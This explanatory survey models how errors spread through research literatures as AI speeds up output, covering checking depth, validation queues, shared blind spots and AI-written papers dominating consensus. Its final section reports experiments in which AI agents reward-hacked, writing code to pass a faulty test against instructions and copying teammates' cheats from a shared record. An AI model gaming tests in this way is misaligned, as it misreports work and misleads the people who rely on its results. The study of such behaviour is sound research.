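The theorems establish less about what happens when errors survive. For one range of low p and large k in the simple process, no fragment is likely to grow much faster than t^0.55, where t is the number of results so far, so any single fragment would make up a shrinking share of the literature. However, this offers little reassurance in practice. The theorem requires p to be at most 1/6 and k to be at least 12/(2p) + 1.5, so the depth must be at least 38. At that depth, the full bound is about 65 million times t^0.55, which is smaller than t only once there are more than 10^17 results. The bound also applies to each fragment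 separately, so many small fragments could still add up to a large share.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open whether the contaminated share can approach 100% when people do some checking. Their survival theorem for the general process applies when p is below 1/(7 − 6ε), or about 14% for ε = 1%. It shows that some error's effects may last forever, but not what share of results they would affect.

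### Several inputs, bad actors and missed errors

Real results usually depend on more than one earlier result. In the model of Brandenberger and colleagues, each new result has m inputs, a number that may vary, and is contaminated if any of them is. The model allows a broad range of rules for choosing inputs, from preferential attachment to picking earlier results with equal probability. In the version of checking that they analyse most closely, a new result's author takes each input in turn and, with probability p, searches it and its ancestors. The search covers everything within k steps of the new result, nearest first, and stops at the first sign of an error.

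The table shows the checking probabilities at which their theorem guarantees elimination, calculated from their formula for preferential attachment with a single initial error.

| Inputs per result | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 86% |
| 2 | no guarantee | 79% | 79% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 71% | 71% |

More inputs help because only the distance to the nearest result with a flag or an error of its own matters. If every route back leads to contaminated work, a result with five inputs is likely to have at least one short route to such a result.

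The comparison makes results with many inputs look better than it should, though. p applies to each input separately, so at p = 71% an author with five inputs skips all the searches only about once in 500 results, while at p = 86% an author with one input skips the search once in seven. More inputs also create more ways for an error to get in, which is why a larger κ was harmful in the earlier equations. In this model the extra searches can make up for that, but only if authors do them.

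The two papers also measure depth differently. In the follow-up, a search that reaches a result also shows whether any of that result's inputs is flagged, so it effectively goes one step further back than a check of the same depth in the original. This is why a depth of 4 is enough in the first row. It also means that success at k = 2 with several inputs contradicts the original theorem about shallow checks less directly than it seems to.

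Some contributors may be trying to do harm. Brandenberger and colleagues let an adversary add a share q of the results, choosing up to r inputs for each one and whether it contains an error of its own. The adversary's best strategy is to build as far as possible from any flag. With p = 95%, ε = 1% and k = 4, their condition guarantees elimination with up to about 7% adversarial results if each has at most two inputs, but only up to 2.6% if each can have ten. The process may well withstand more than the condition guarantees.

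A check may also catch a result's own error only some of the time, in which case the guarantees still hold with p multiplied by the probability of catching it. A single-input field in which authors check every new result therefore needs checks that catch at least 86% of the errors they reach. A field with five inputs per result would need about 71%. Reviewers who miss a quarter of errors would be good enough for the five-input field but not for the single-input one, however many papers they review.

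This substitution assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the error. If all checkers share a blind spot, as may happen when they are copies of one AI model, they will miss an error in that spot no matter how many times they check.

When authors make one check per result, errors also survive with positive probability whenever p is below ε, at any depth. Each check removes at most one source of contamination, so new own errors then create sources faster than checks remove them. When authors check each input separately, the average number of checks per result replaces p in this condition. For a field with one input per result, the condition adds to the earlier one only if ε is above 1/6. At lower error rates, errors can survive even when checks are more common than own errors.

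How researchers choose which results to build on also matters. If the chance of building on a result grows with the cube of its number of users, or faster, errors can survive at any checking depth k and any p below 1. By chance, one contaminated result more than k steps from the original error can become so popular that everybody builds directly on it from then on. Every check then covers the same few steps and misses the error. Ordinary preferential attachment is too weak for this, because other results, including those near the error, keep attracting some users. But AI agents that all rank earlier work with the same search tool might concentrate on a few results far more than human researchers do, and could then check often without ever finding the error.

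### What the simulations add

The theorems leave a wide gap between the conditions that guarantee errors are eliminated and those under which they can survive, so Brandenberger and colleagues also ran simulations. They started with a chain of 25 results, of which the first was wrong and the others had no errors of their own. They then added 2,000 new results under preferential attachment and recorded whether any unflagged results remained at the end. They varied the checking probability from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, the depth from 1 to 10, and the number of inputs per result between one, two and five, with 20 runs for each combination. In one set of runs, new results had no errors of their own. In another, each had a 25% chance of one.

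In both sets, more frequent and deeper checks eliminated more errors. A wider range of combinations of p and k eliminated them when results had more inputs. Because all the runs used the same kind of search, this is better evidence for the benefit of multiple inputs than a comparison between the two papers' theorems. It still doesn't account for the extra work behind that benefit, since authors with more inputs also did more searching.

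Brandenberger and colleagues conjecture that each depth has a critical p, below which errors can survive and above which they always die out (a phase transition). They also conjecture that more checking never makes errors less likely to be eliminated, but they proved this only for the simple process in which every result has one input.

The simulations can't locate the transition precisely. If all 20 runs for a combination end in elimination, the true chance of survival could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. An error that survives for 2,000 steps may also die out later. The share of contaminated results at each combination would be a more useful measurement for research policy, because a field can tolerate an error that survives only in one obscure area.

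The model also simplifies by assuming that authors choose each input independently of the others. Real authors mostly choose related work, which tends to share ancestors. Related inputs therefore offer fewer separate routes to an error or a flag than the same number of unrelated ones, so the model probably overstates how much multiple inputs help. Brandenberger and colleagues list correlated choices among their open problems, and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues had already called for a measure of similarity between results.

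### Checking at AI speed

In slides about their work, Brandenberger and colleagues mention systems in which AI agents contribute to a shared body of knowledge. Their model measures time by the number of results added rather than in days. If such a system produces results ten times as fast and every author still checks with the same p and k, errors spread to the same number of results before someone flags them, but they are flagged ten times sooner.

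This is the opposite of what happened when the validation lag was fixed in calendar time. The two models describe different kinds of checking. An author can look for a gap in a proof while building on it, but an error that only a new measurement could expose may stay hidden no matter how many people build on the result.

Speed does matter if checking can't keep up. Suppose people can check 90% of new results, then output rises tenfold while the number of checks stays the same. The share checked, p, falls to 9%. In the original model with k = 5 and a low ε, errors that were certain to be eliminated could now survive.

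A rough calculation gives an idea of when the contaminated share would run away. Let y be the chance that a new result is contaminated before any check, which the earlier equation puts at 1 − (1 − ε)·exp(−κFx). Suppose a check always finds the contamination, wherever it comes from, and the author then withholds the result. Among the results that do come out, the contaminated share is

x = (1 − p)·y/(1 − p·y)

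The threshold for runaway is now κF(1 − p) = 1. The table adds checking by authors to the earlier speed-up example (κ = 1.5, ε = 2%), in which κF rose from 0.59 to 1.49.

| Situation | κF | p | Contaminated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 0.59 | 90% | 0.2% |
| After, with as many checks per result | 1.49 | 90% | 0.2% |
| After, with half of new results checked | 1.49 | 50% | 4% |
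| After, with the same number of checks in total | 1.49 | 9% | 54% |

Without any checks by authors, the share after the speed-up was 60%. So checking 9% of results hardly helps, while checking half is enough to prevent runaway. Preventing runaway takes much less checking than the 86% needed to guarantee elimination in the original model, because eliminating every trace of every error is a far stricter goal. The calculation overstates the benefit of checking by assuming that checks go back far enough and never miss anything. It also slightly understates the benefit by ignoring the earlier results that authors flag along the way.

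In the original model with k = 5, a check covers up to six results, including the new one, so at p = 6/7 about five results are examined for every one produced. If examining a result takes a tenth of the work of producing one, about a third of all research effort goes into checking. If it takes as much work as producing one, the figure is 84%. Brandenberger and colleagues call this a constant fraction of effort because the amount of checking per result doesn't grow with the literature, but that fraction can still be most of the total effort.

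Results with several inputs take more work to check. If each result has five inputs, a new result can have 30 ancestors within two steps and 155 within three. The real numbers are lower because some of these will be the same result reached by different routes. Sound work takes the most effort to check, since the search stops early only if it finds an error.

A public record of checks would greatly reduce the work of checking. In the model, authors re-examine earlier results that others have already examined. If checks were perfect and everybody could see who had checked what, each result would need only about one examination. If checks miss errors, some repetition is worthwhile, because a second independent check may catch what the first one missed. The record would then have to show how thorough each check was and who or what did it.

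The model also assumes that everybody sees a flag immediately and never uses the flagged result again. Retracted papers are still cited for years after the notice, which suggests that this is too optimistic. If people continue to build on a flagged result at a steady rate and some of them skip the check, new contaminated descendants will keep appearing and the error can't die out. Its share of the literature may still be small, because any author who does check will see the flag after one step. Looking up flags automatically would also take much less work than examining derivations, provided that somebody records the flags where AI agents will find them.

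Authors can also flag sound work by mistake. This never happens in the model, where everything between an error and the new result is contaminated. But authors who flagged every paper on a real citation path would discard some sound work, as would a recall based on citations.

The model leaves out time more completely than anything else. It assumes that each check ends before the next result arrives, which is reasonable when papers appear slowly and reading one takes a day. If a check takes a week and a new result appears every hour, 168 results arrive during the check. The author can hold back the new result until the check ends, but others can keep building on the earlier work being checked, because no errors in it have been flagged yet. Fast research can therefore spread errors further even if every author checks, unless the checks speed up as well.

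## What happens when results arrive faster than they can be validated

The validation lag includes both the time a check takes and any time a result waits because the people who could check it are busy with earlier ones.

Queueing theory describes how long it waits. Suppose results join a single queue at random times, and a community validates them one by one, either clearing a result or exposing its error. The validation rate is the number of results it could handle per month if it always had work. Dividing the arrival rate by the validation rate gives the utilisation. In the simplest model, where the length of a check follows an exponential distribution, the average time from release to the end of the check is

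W = 1/(validation rate − arrival rate)

Little's law then gives the average number of results in the queue, which is the arrival rate multiplied by W.

The unvalidated share F depends on this delay. The total time in this queue is also exponentially distributed. If dependence ages are too, with mean m, then F = W/(W + m). The table uses an invented capacity of 100 results a month and an m of one month, which might suit AI agents that quickly reuse each other's work.

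| New results a month | Utilisation | Average time to validation | Average number in the queue | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 0.05 months | 4 | 5% |
| 95 | 95% | 0.2 months | 19 | 17% |
| 99 | 99% | 1 month | 99 | 50% |
| 99.5 | 99.5% | 2 months | 199 | 67% |

With κ = 1.5, runaway begins when F passes two-thirds. This field reaches that threshold at 99.5 results a month, while it still validates every result. Output is then only about a quarter higher than in the first row, but F is fourteen times as high.

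Delays like these build up slowly, though. At 99 results a month, the queue would take decades to settle at its long-run average, so a few years of records could understate the problem. The delays would also have little effect in a field that reuses work slowly. If m is four years, a two-month delay makes F only 4%. If output and capacity both rise tenfold, W falls to a tenth.

When more than 100 results arrive each month, the queue keeps growing and W has no long-run average. At 150 a month, 1,200 results are waiting after two years, and a new one waits a year to be validated.

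### When only part of the output gets validated

A community that can't keep up may validate some results promptly and ignore the rest. Coverage c is then capacity divided by output, and the effective unvalidated share is 1 − c(1 − F). With F at 5%, this share rises from 37% at an output of 150 a month to 90% at 1,000.

If the results that get validated are checked almost immediately, runaway begins when output exceeds κ/(κ − 1) times capacity. That is 3 times capacity for κ = 1.5 and 6 times for κ = 1.2, and runaway never happens if κ is below 1. This assumes that validators choose results at random and that researchers use validated and unvalidated results equally often. Researchers could avoid the problem by building only on validated results, but at an output of 1,000 results a month they would have to ignore nine-tenths of the literature.

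Reviewers could instead give every result less time. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if output rises k-fold and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the average review time per manuscript falls to roughly 1/k. This may be better than fully checking only some results. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) assumes that each extra hour of review catches a fixed fraction of the remaining detectable errors. Under that assumption, if a full check catches 95% of errors and output rises to three times capacity, short checks of everything catch 63% of errors, while full checks of a third of the results catch 32%. With κ = 1.5, short checks let output reach about seven times capacity before runaway begins. But they work only where a partial check can find errors, and a third of a replication experiment may reveal nothing.

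### Work that comes back

Finding errors also creates more work. In an invented example, 80 new results a month arrive at a community that can check 100. If 5% prove wrong and each wrong result sends back six results that depend on it, 24 results need rechecking every month. The load is then 104, which exceeds capacity, so the backlog keeps growing. If the rechecked results also fail 5% of the time and each failure sends back six more, the load rises to about 114.

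The number of dependents probably won't stay at six, because a result gains more the longer it waits. Suppose an unvalidated result gains six dependents a month. With a backlog of 67, a new result waits two-thirds of a month and has four dependents by the time it is checked. Validators working at full capacity find five wrong results a month, so 20 dependents go back into the queue and use up all the spare capacity. Any larger backlog keeps growing, even though only 80 new results arrive each month. A brief surge in output could therefore permanently overload a field unless people add capacity or abandon part of the backlog.

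*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar threshold for computing services that run AI models. An overloaded service can switch to faster but worse answers, which lead some users to try again. The backlog then clears only if requests, including retries, arrive more slowly than the service can handle them.

Returned work also makes the human time per task more uneven. Bartolucci and Vivo modelled teams that review AI drafts and later repair the errors they missed. The wait before a task starts is proportional to 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of the human time per task divided by its mean. Suppose a task takes an average of one hour by hand, with a standard deviation of half an hour. With AI, each task takes half an hour to review, but one in twenty comes back for eight hours of repairs. AI then reduces the average human time per task from 60 to 54 minutes. But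 if eight tasks arrive every ten hours, their formula gives an average wait of 5.5 hours with AI and 2.5 hours without it.

AI can help a team that is already overloaded. When 105 tasks arrive every 100 hours, the queue grows without limit if the team works by hand, but not if it uses AI. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI helps such a team only if reviewing a draft and making the expected repairs takes less time than doing the task by hand, and only if the team uses AI for enough of its tasks. They also show that when a queue is long, reviewers who want to minimise total costs should check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, so the share of drafts reviewed may fall when output is highest.

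### How authors and reviewers respond

The queue calculations treat the number and quality of submissions as given, but overload can change both. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* assumes that reviewers verify every paper while verification pressure is at most 1, and a share q = 1/pressure above that. They judge the rest by superficial signals. Let r be the variance of the errors in those judgments divided by the variance of the papers' true value. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

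1/√(1 + (1 − q)²·r)

With r = 1, the correlation is 0.89 at a pressure of 2 and 0.74 at a pressure of 10. The formula is probably too optimistic, because it gives every paper a blend of the two kinds of score. If each paper instead gets either a verified score or a superficial one, which is the model's stated assumption, (1 − q) replaces (1 − q)² and the correlation at a pressure of 2 falls to 0.82. Assuming full verification up to a pressure of 1 also leaves out the delays that build up just below capacity.

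Authors in this model divide their effort between sound work and making a paper look good. Looking good helps them only when nobody verifies the paper, so its reward grows as q falls. If that reward exceeds the return on even the first bit of sound work, the author's best choice is to do none. The paper treats this collapse of sound work as the default outcome of AI-driven growth, but that conclusion holds only if verification capacity stays fixed while the number of claims grows.

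*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models a related feedback loop, in which overworked reviewers rely on superficial checks and authors then write papers to pass them. A temporary intervention can reverse the loop. In one simulation, a reward for careful review had to last 43 units of time before careful review would keep spreading without it. The parameters are illustrative, so these units don't correspond to months or years.

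Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, apply the formula for W to a journal that has a fixed amount of reviewer time and receives genuine papers, flawed papers and valid but trivial papers. AI can screen out flawed papers, but the same screen can't remove trivial ones because they contain no error. If the journal can review 100 papers a month and receives 60 genuine, 20 flawed and 15 trivial ones, the average paper spends 0.2 months in review. If AI removes half of the flawed papers, the average falls to 0.07 months. But if trivial submissions then rise to 27, it increases to 0.33 months, longer than before the journal used AI. Bichler and Gopal prove more generally that AI shortens the delay only if it frees more capacity than the additional submissions use.

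Genuine authors may also leave, because long delays make the journal less attractive and because its approval is worth less when reviewers endorse junk by mistake. Each departure raises the share of junk. In Bichler and Gopal's numerical example, the flow of genuine papers falls from 0.97 to 0.73 as the flow of junk rises from 0.1 to 0.4. When the flow of junk reaches about 0.68, the flow of genuine papers is still 0.29, but it drops to zero with a small further increase in junk. This collapse requires reviewers to endorse some junk. If they never do, authors face longer delays but the journal's approval keeps its value. A collapse would remove one of the signals people use to decide which research is safe to build on.

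*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) shows that verified knowledge can fall even if the number of researchers submitting stays the same. In his model, editors can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good its author is. Ambitious papers take a lot of effort to produce, so weaker researchers seldom imitate them, and editors can use ambition to decide which papers deserve thorough review. When papers become easier to produce, ambition becomes a less reliable sign of the author's ability. Editors must then demand even larger papers, which take more time to review, or treat strong and weak work more alike.

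Past some level of technology, further progress never increases, and may reduce, the knowledge that the best possible editor can verify with a given amount of reviewer time. If progress reduces what reviewers' time achieves, they may also volunteer less of it. For example, if 10% more reviewer time would verify 5% more knowledge, then under one standard cost function this response turns an initial 3% loss of verified knowledge into a 4% loss.

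Achim proves a continuing decline only under extra conditions. Without them, the decline may level off once editors treat all authors alike. If editors could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time. The theorem shows that a threshold exists, but not where real journals fall relative to it. Verification capacity could also shrink because, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, AI adoption is eliminating the apprenticeships that train future verifiers.

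### Fast validators that make mistakes

More capacity doesn't solve everything, because validators can accept wrong results. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, studied AI systems that generate candidate results, keep those that a verifier accepts, and retrain on them. Let M be the chance that a candidate is both valid and new, and U the chance that it is invalid. The verifier accepts valid candidates with probability r and invalid ones with probability δ. Among newly accepted results, the invalid share is then about

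δU/(rM + δU)

Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the verifier accepts 90% of valid candidates and 1% of invalid ones. Among accepted results that are new, the invalid share is 5% when one candidate in ten is a new valid result, 36% when one in a hundred is, and 85% when one in a thousand is. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. As a system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid results become rarer, and a verifier that used to be good enough no longer is. To keep the invalid share at 5% when one candidate in a hundred is a new valid result, the verifier could accept only about one in a thousand invalid candidates.

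The formula counts a wrong result every time the verifier accepts it but a valid one only once, so it overstates the problem if the system keeps generating the same wrong results. It also assumes that the share of invalid candidates doesn't fall as the system improves. Still, the trap can occur without a backlog. It raises ε, the rate at which the results people build on contain errors of their own, and a faster system would reach the trap sooner.

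### Which remedies keep up with growth

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares review load (the total reviewer time that submissions need) with capacity (the reviewer time available). If load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load eventually exceeds capacity. If capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying it by k delays overload by ln k/ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of the load. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Capacity must grow by at least the same percentage as load each year to prevent overload permanently.

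Naito therefore proposes that institutions cap the load they admit to review. He proves that when demand keeps growing at rate g, the backlog stays bounded only if the admitted share of submissions falls towards zero at the same rate. The cap protects the quality of the reviews that take place, but not later research if people also build on papers that weren't admitted, because the admitted share is then the coverage c.

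Other responses to the problem are more hopeful. The table gives rough estimates, based on Naito's formula and assumed factors, of how many years each would postpone runaway in a field with κ = 1.5.

| Measure | Factor gained | Output grows 30% a year | Output doubles every year | Output grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many validators | 2 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Validating the most-used results first | 9 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
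| AI does 90% of every check | 10 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Computers check proofs and people read one statement in 50 | 50 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

AI can do some of the validation. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, a difference the first human reviewers had missed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses AI to filter out invalid mathematical solutions before experts see them, while trying to keep the valid ones.

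However, if people must do a fixed share of every check, AI can raise capacity only by a fixed factor, which can't exceed 10 if that share is 10%. Capacity can keep up with output at any growth rate only if AI does the whole check. Naito objects that someone would then have to verify the AI verifier. This objection is strong if a person must answer for each result, but weaker if people can measure the verifier's error rate on a sample. Extra AI reviewers may also add less than the first ones did, because they repeat some of the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found an overlap of 21% between the points raised by pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

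Computer-checked proofs come closest to a permanent solution. Checking a finished formal proof usually takes far less work than finding it, so computers can keep up even if output grows tenfold every year. People still have to read the main formal statements, but not the intermediate lemmas. If they read a constant share of the statements, their work still grows with output, which is why the table shows a finite delay. Naito excludes fields with mechanical checks from his argument.

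Triage means using scarce validation capacity where it does the most good, for example on heavily used results. Suppose the most-used fraction f of results receives f^(1/3) of all uses, as in a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A field with κ = 1.5 then needs to validate only one result in 27 to cover a third of its dependences, which is enough to prevent runaway. With random selection it would have to validate one in three, which is 9 times as many and gives the factor in the table. This factor assumes that validators can tell in advance which results people will use, and that heavily used results have no more inputs than others.

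Reviewers could also prioritize claims by criteria other than use. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* gives an illustrative priority score that multiplies together a claim's uncertainty, importance and neglect, the reviewer's competence and independence, and the expected gain from a deeper check, then divides by the resources the check would take. Nobody could calculate such a score exactly, but quick estimates may be enough. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) shows how much even a weak screen can help. If 1% of records are worth verifying and a screen reveals a thousandth of a bit of information about each, screening 100 records for every one verified could raise the share of verified records that were worth verifying to as much as 20%. But the gain grows at most with the square root of the number screened, and only logarithmically if the scores follow a bell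 curve. A hundredfold rise in output would therefore increase the benefit of screening at most tenfold.

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) finds that if reviewers' accuracy falls steeply with their workload, removing some papers by lottery before review can raise the quality of the papers journals accept. Fees can also reduce submissions, though *The Price of Submission* (2026) points out that they don't make reviewers more careful.

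### Tests that take a fixed time

A two-year trial takes two years however many people and computers are available. Errors that appear only after a device has been in use for two years also take that long to find. Enough laboratories would remove the queue, but L would still be two years. By Little's law, 100 results a month would mean 2,400 trials running at once, and 1,000 a month would mean 24,000.

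Fast enough reuse then pushes any field with κ above 1 into the runaway regime, as in the earlier example with a two-year lag. With that lag, κ = 1.5 and exponentially distributed ages, dependences would have to be at least 22 months old on average to keep F below two-thirds. So such a field can't safely build on its own results much faster than it tests them, whatever its growth rate.

A preliminary test could help, but it would have to be fast as well as accurate. In a field with κ = 1.5 where new work builds on month-old results, a test that takes a month would have to catch 91% of errors to prevent runaway, while one that takes a week would have to catch just over 40%.

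## Errors shared by many AI-produced results

Most of the models above treat errors as independent. But copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, and so may researchers who share a dataset or a piece of software. For example, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents lost 81 of their 269 certified bounds because of a single faulty checker.

In one hypothetical set of 100 results, each result has its own 2% chance of being wrong. In another, all 100 depend on one method, which has a 2% chance of a flaw that makes every result wrong.

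| | Independent errors | One possible common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none is wrong | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more are wrong | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 1 in 50 |

The shared flaw rarely occurs, but when it does, many results are wrong at once. Because it is rare, an auditor who examined all 100 results would usually find nothing wrong, and the field would look healthy.

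How shared errors affect later work depends on how that work uses its inputs. A result that needs five of the 100 inherits an error 9.6% of the time if errors are independent, but only 2% of the time if they come from the common flaw. Shared errors do harm when a result needs only one of two inputs to be right. Both inputs fail 0.04% of the time if errors are independent and 2% of the time with the common flaw, fifty times as often. Support from a majority of inputs loses its value for the same reason. Shared errors therefore matter most where people rely on several supports or checks.

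### Checkers with the same blind spots

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, works out what repeated checking achieves when all the checkers miss the same errors. Let b be the share of errors in this common blind spot, and let d be the chance that one checker catches any other error. If m checkers work independently and authors fix everything they find, the error rate falls from ε to

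ε·[b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^m]

Adding checkers shrinks the second term in the brackets, but the rate can't fall below εb. The table uses invented values, with ε at 2%, d at 80%, and each checker wrongly flagging 5% of sound results.

| Checkers | Errors left, no blind spot | Errors left, b = 30% | Sound results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.88% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.66% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.61% | 14% |
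| 10 | practically none | 0.60% | 40% |

When checkers share a blind spot, going from three checkers to ten removes almost no additional errors and nearly triples the false alarms. Only about 3% of the results that ten checkers flag are wrong.

A blind spot also makes a checker look better than it is if the planted errors used to test it happen to lie outside the blind spot. With b at 30%, one checker catches 80% of those planted errors but only 56% of all errors.

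Even a small blind spot can cause runaway. In the earlier example of a fast field with κF = 1.49 and ε = 2%, authors checked 90% of new results and kept the contaminated share at 0.2%. Suppose 5% of errors lie in a blind spot that all these checks share. Only one new result in a thousand introduces such an error, but these errors spread as if nobody were checking, and the contaminated share rises to 58% under the contamination equation. This is a worst case because it assumes that checkers never suspect a result derived from such an error.

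Repeating experiments can fail in the same way. In Pollanen's candidate-gene example, requiring two independent positive studies raised Λ, the ratio of true-positive to false-positive rates, from 7 to 49 and prevented the collapse. If half of the repeat studies instead reproduce the original outcome because an AI agent has run the same data through the same code, Λ rises only to 9. With q = 0.1, qΛ is then 0.9, so reliability still falls towards zero.

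*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a more extreme case, "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim and the claim later passes for a confirmed finding although nobody has done a new experiment. Chauhan concedes that there is no direct evidence of this yet. The paper also estimates that an AI research pipeline amplifies the literature's bias towards positive findings by a factor of 2.18, but that figure is the product of three assumed multipliers.

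There is better evidence that AI models share errors. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model as a reviewer therefore probably helps less than one might expect. Gutiérrez recommends adding a different kind of check, such as a formal proof, a new source of evidence or human expertise.

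Outside checking can help a great deal if the checkers see different errors. In another of Gutiérrez's models, 7.5% of true statements turn false in each round and 5% of false ones get corrected, so the false share settles at 60%. Adding one outside checker who corrects another 19% of false statements each round lowers it to 24%. Gutiérrez chose these values to illustrate the model and didn't fit them to data. The calculation also leaves out the blind spot. If outside checkers can't see 30% of the false statements, one checker lowers the false share only to about 40%, and adding more can't bring it below 31%.

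### When AI-written papers outvote the others

Researchers who can't read a whole literature may ask an AI to summarise it. Kuhle models a summary that reports the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. In the model, each careful paper is right with probability q, independently of the others, while AI-written papers all give the same answer as the AI that wrote them.

If the AI is right, the majority is right as well. If it is wrong, only careful papers can give the correct answer. When a share s of the literature is AI-written, the correct papers make up (1 − s)q of it, and they form a majority only if

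s < 1 − 1/(2q)

If the AI produced less than a certain share of the papers in a large literature, a summary that follows the majority result is almost certainly correct. Above that share, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is, and everyone who relies on the summary makes the same mistake. That share is always below one half, because some careful papers are also wrong and add to the AI's wrong results.

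Kuhle also considers the case where the AI reviews papers. If it accepts every paper that agrees with it but only a share r of those that disagree, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

| Chance that a careful paper is right | Threshold without AI review | Threshold if AI review accepts half of dissenting papers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | none: the AI's answer always wins |
| 80% | 37.5% | 17% |
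| 95% | 47% | 30% |

In the top row, the AI's answer prevails even if people wrote every paper, because the review removes too many of the papers that could correct it. Kuhle therefore suggests basing summaries on unreviewed preprints, which restores the higher threshold.

Summaries could also give AI-written papers less weight. If 80% of papers are AI-written and q is 80%, each AI-written paper must count for less than 15% as much as a careful paper. Someone would have to identify these papers, which is hard if authors don't disclose how they worked.

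The thresholds depend on what "AI-written" means. Kuhle uses the term for papers that adopt the AI's answer without independent work, so a paper that uses AI only to write up an experiment doesn't count. If only half of the papers written with AI adopt its answer and the rest are independent, the threshold for q = 80% doubles from 37.5% to 75%. Human authors also share assumptions and data, which would lower the threshold. A good summary would weigh the evidence instead of counting papers. A captured consensus may be at least as accurate as a typical paper, since the AI may be right more often than most authors, but the literature can no longer correct the AI when it is wrong.

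### More studies with more similar errors

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared tendencies in the hypotheses that AI models propose. The researchers gave 26 language models the open questions from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the preprints' authors to rate some of the models' hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

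The models seldom proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist. Human authors did so in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models in fewer than 0.4%. In 91% of the cases where the authors had proposed such a null hypothesis, no model did. Models from eight providers seem to share this blind spot, although the authors may have known of preliminary results that the models didn't have.

AI judges weren't much help in sorting good ideas from bad ones. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.35 at most, and they seldom gave a low score. They also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 7.3 out of 9, compared with 6.2 for the authors'.

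Some evidence points away from uniformity. In one study, models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as diverse as those of human authors, while other models' hypotheses were much more alike. Most of the models in the study are also well behind those of late 2026.

Bao and colleagues then simulated a field that averages many studies of each question. If each of n studies has error variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the mean squared error of the average is

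bias² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Running more studies reduces only the error that the studies don't share. If each study has variance σ², the average of ten unbiased studies with independent errors has an expected squared error of 0.1σ². For a hundred unbiased studies whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, it is 0.109σ². A tenfold increase in output can therefore make the average slightly less accurate if it introduces a modest correlation between errors.

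In the simulation, greater use of AI increases the number of studies, but it also increases the correlation, the shared bias and the share of null results that never become visible. Collective error falls at first because the field gains studies, then rises as extra studies matter less and the harms keep growing. The turning point comes at a lower level of AI use in mature fields, which already have many studies. Bao and colleagues assumed the parameters, so the simulation can't be used to locate the turning point in a real field, and they call it an illustration rather than evidence. There is a turning point because they also assumed that AI increases the correlation and bias. Without those harms, full automation would be best.

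Hidden null results have a large effect in the simulation. A fully automated field scores 0.76 if all null results are visible and 0.56 if 85% of them are hidden, on a scale where 1 means no error. Most of that drop isn't due to AI, since the simulation assumes that human researchers already hide 75% of null results. When the true effect is zero, hiding 75% of null results inflates the average visible estimate by 0.48σ, and hiding 85% inflates it by 0.59σ.

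### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also develop shared faults by copying each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

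Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

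Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, only 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

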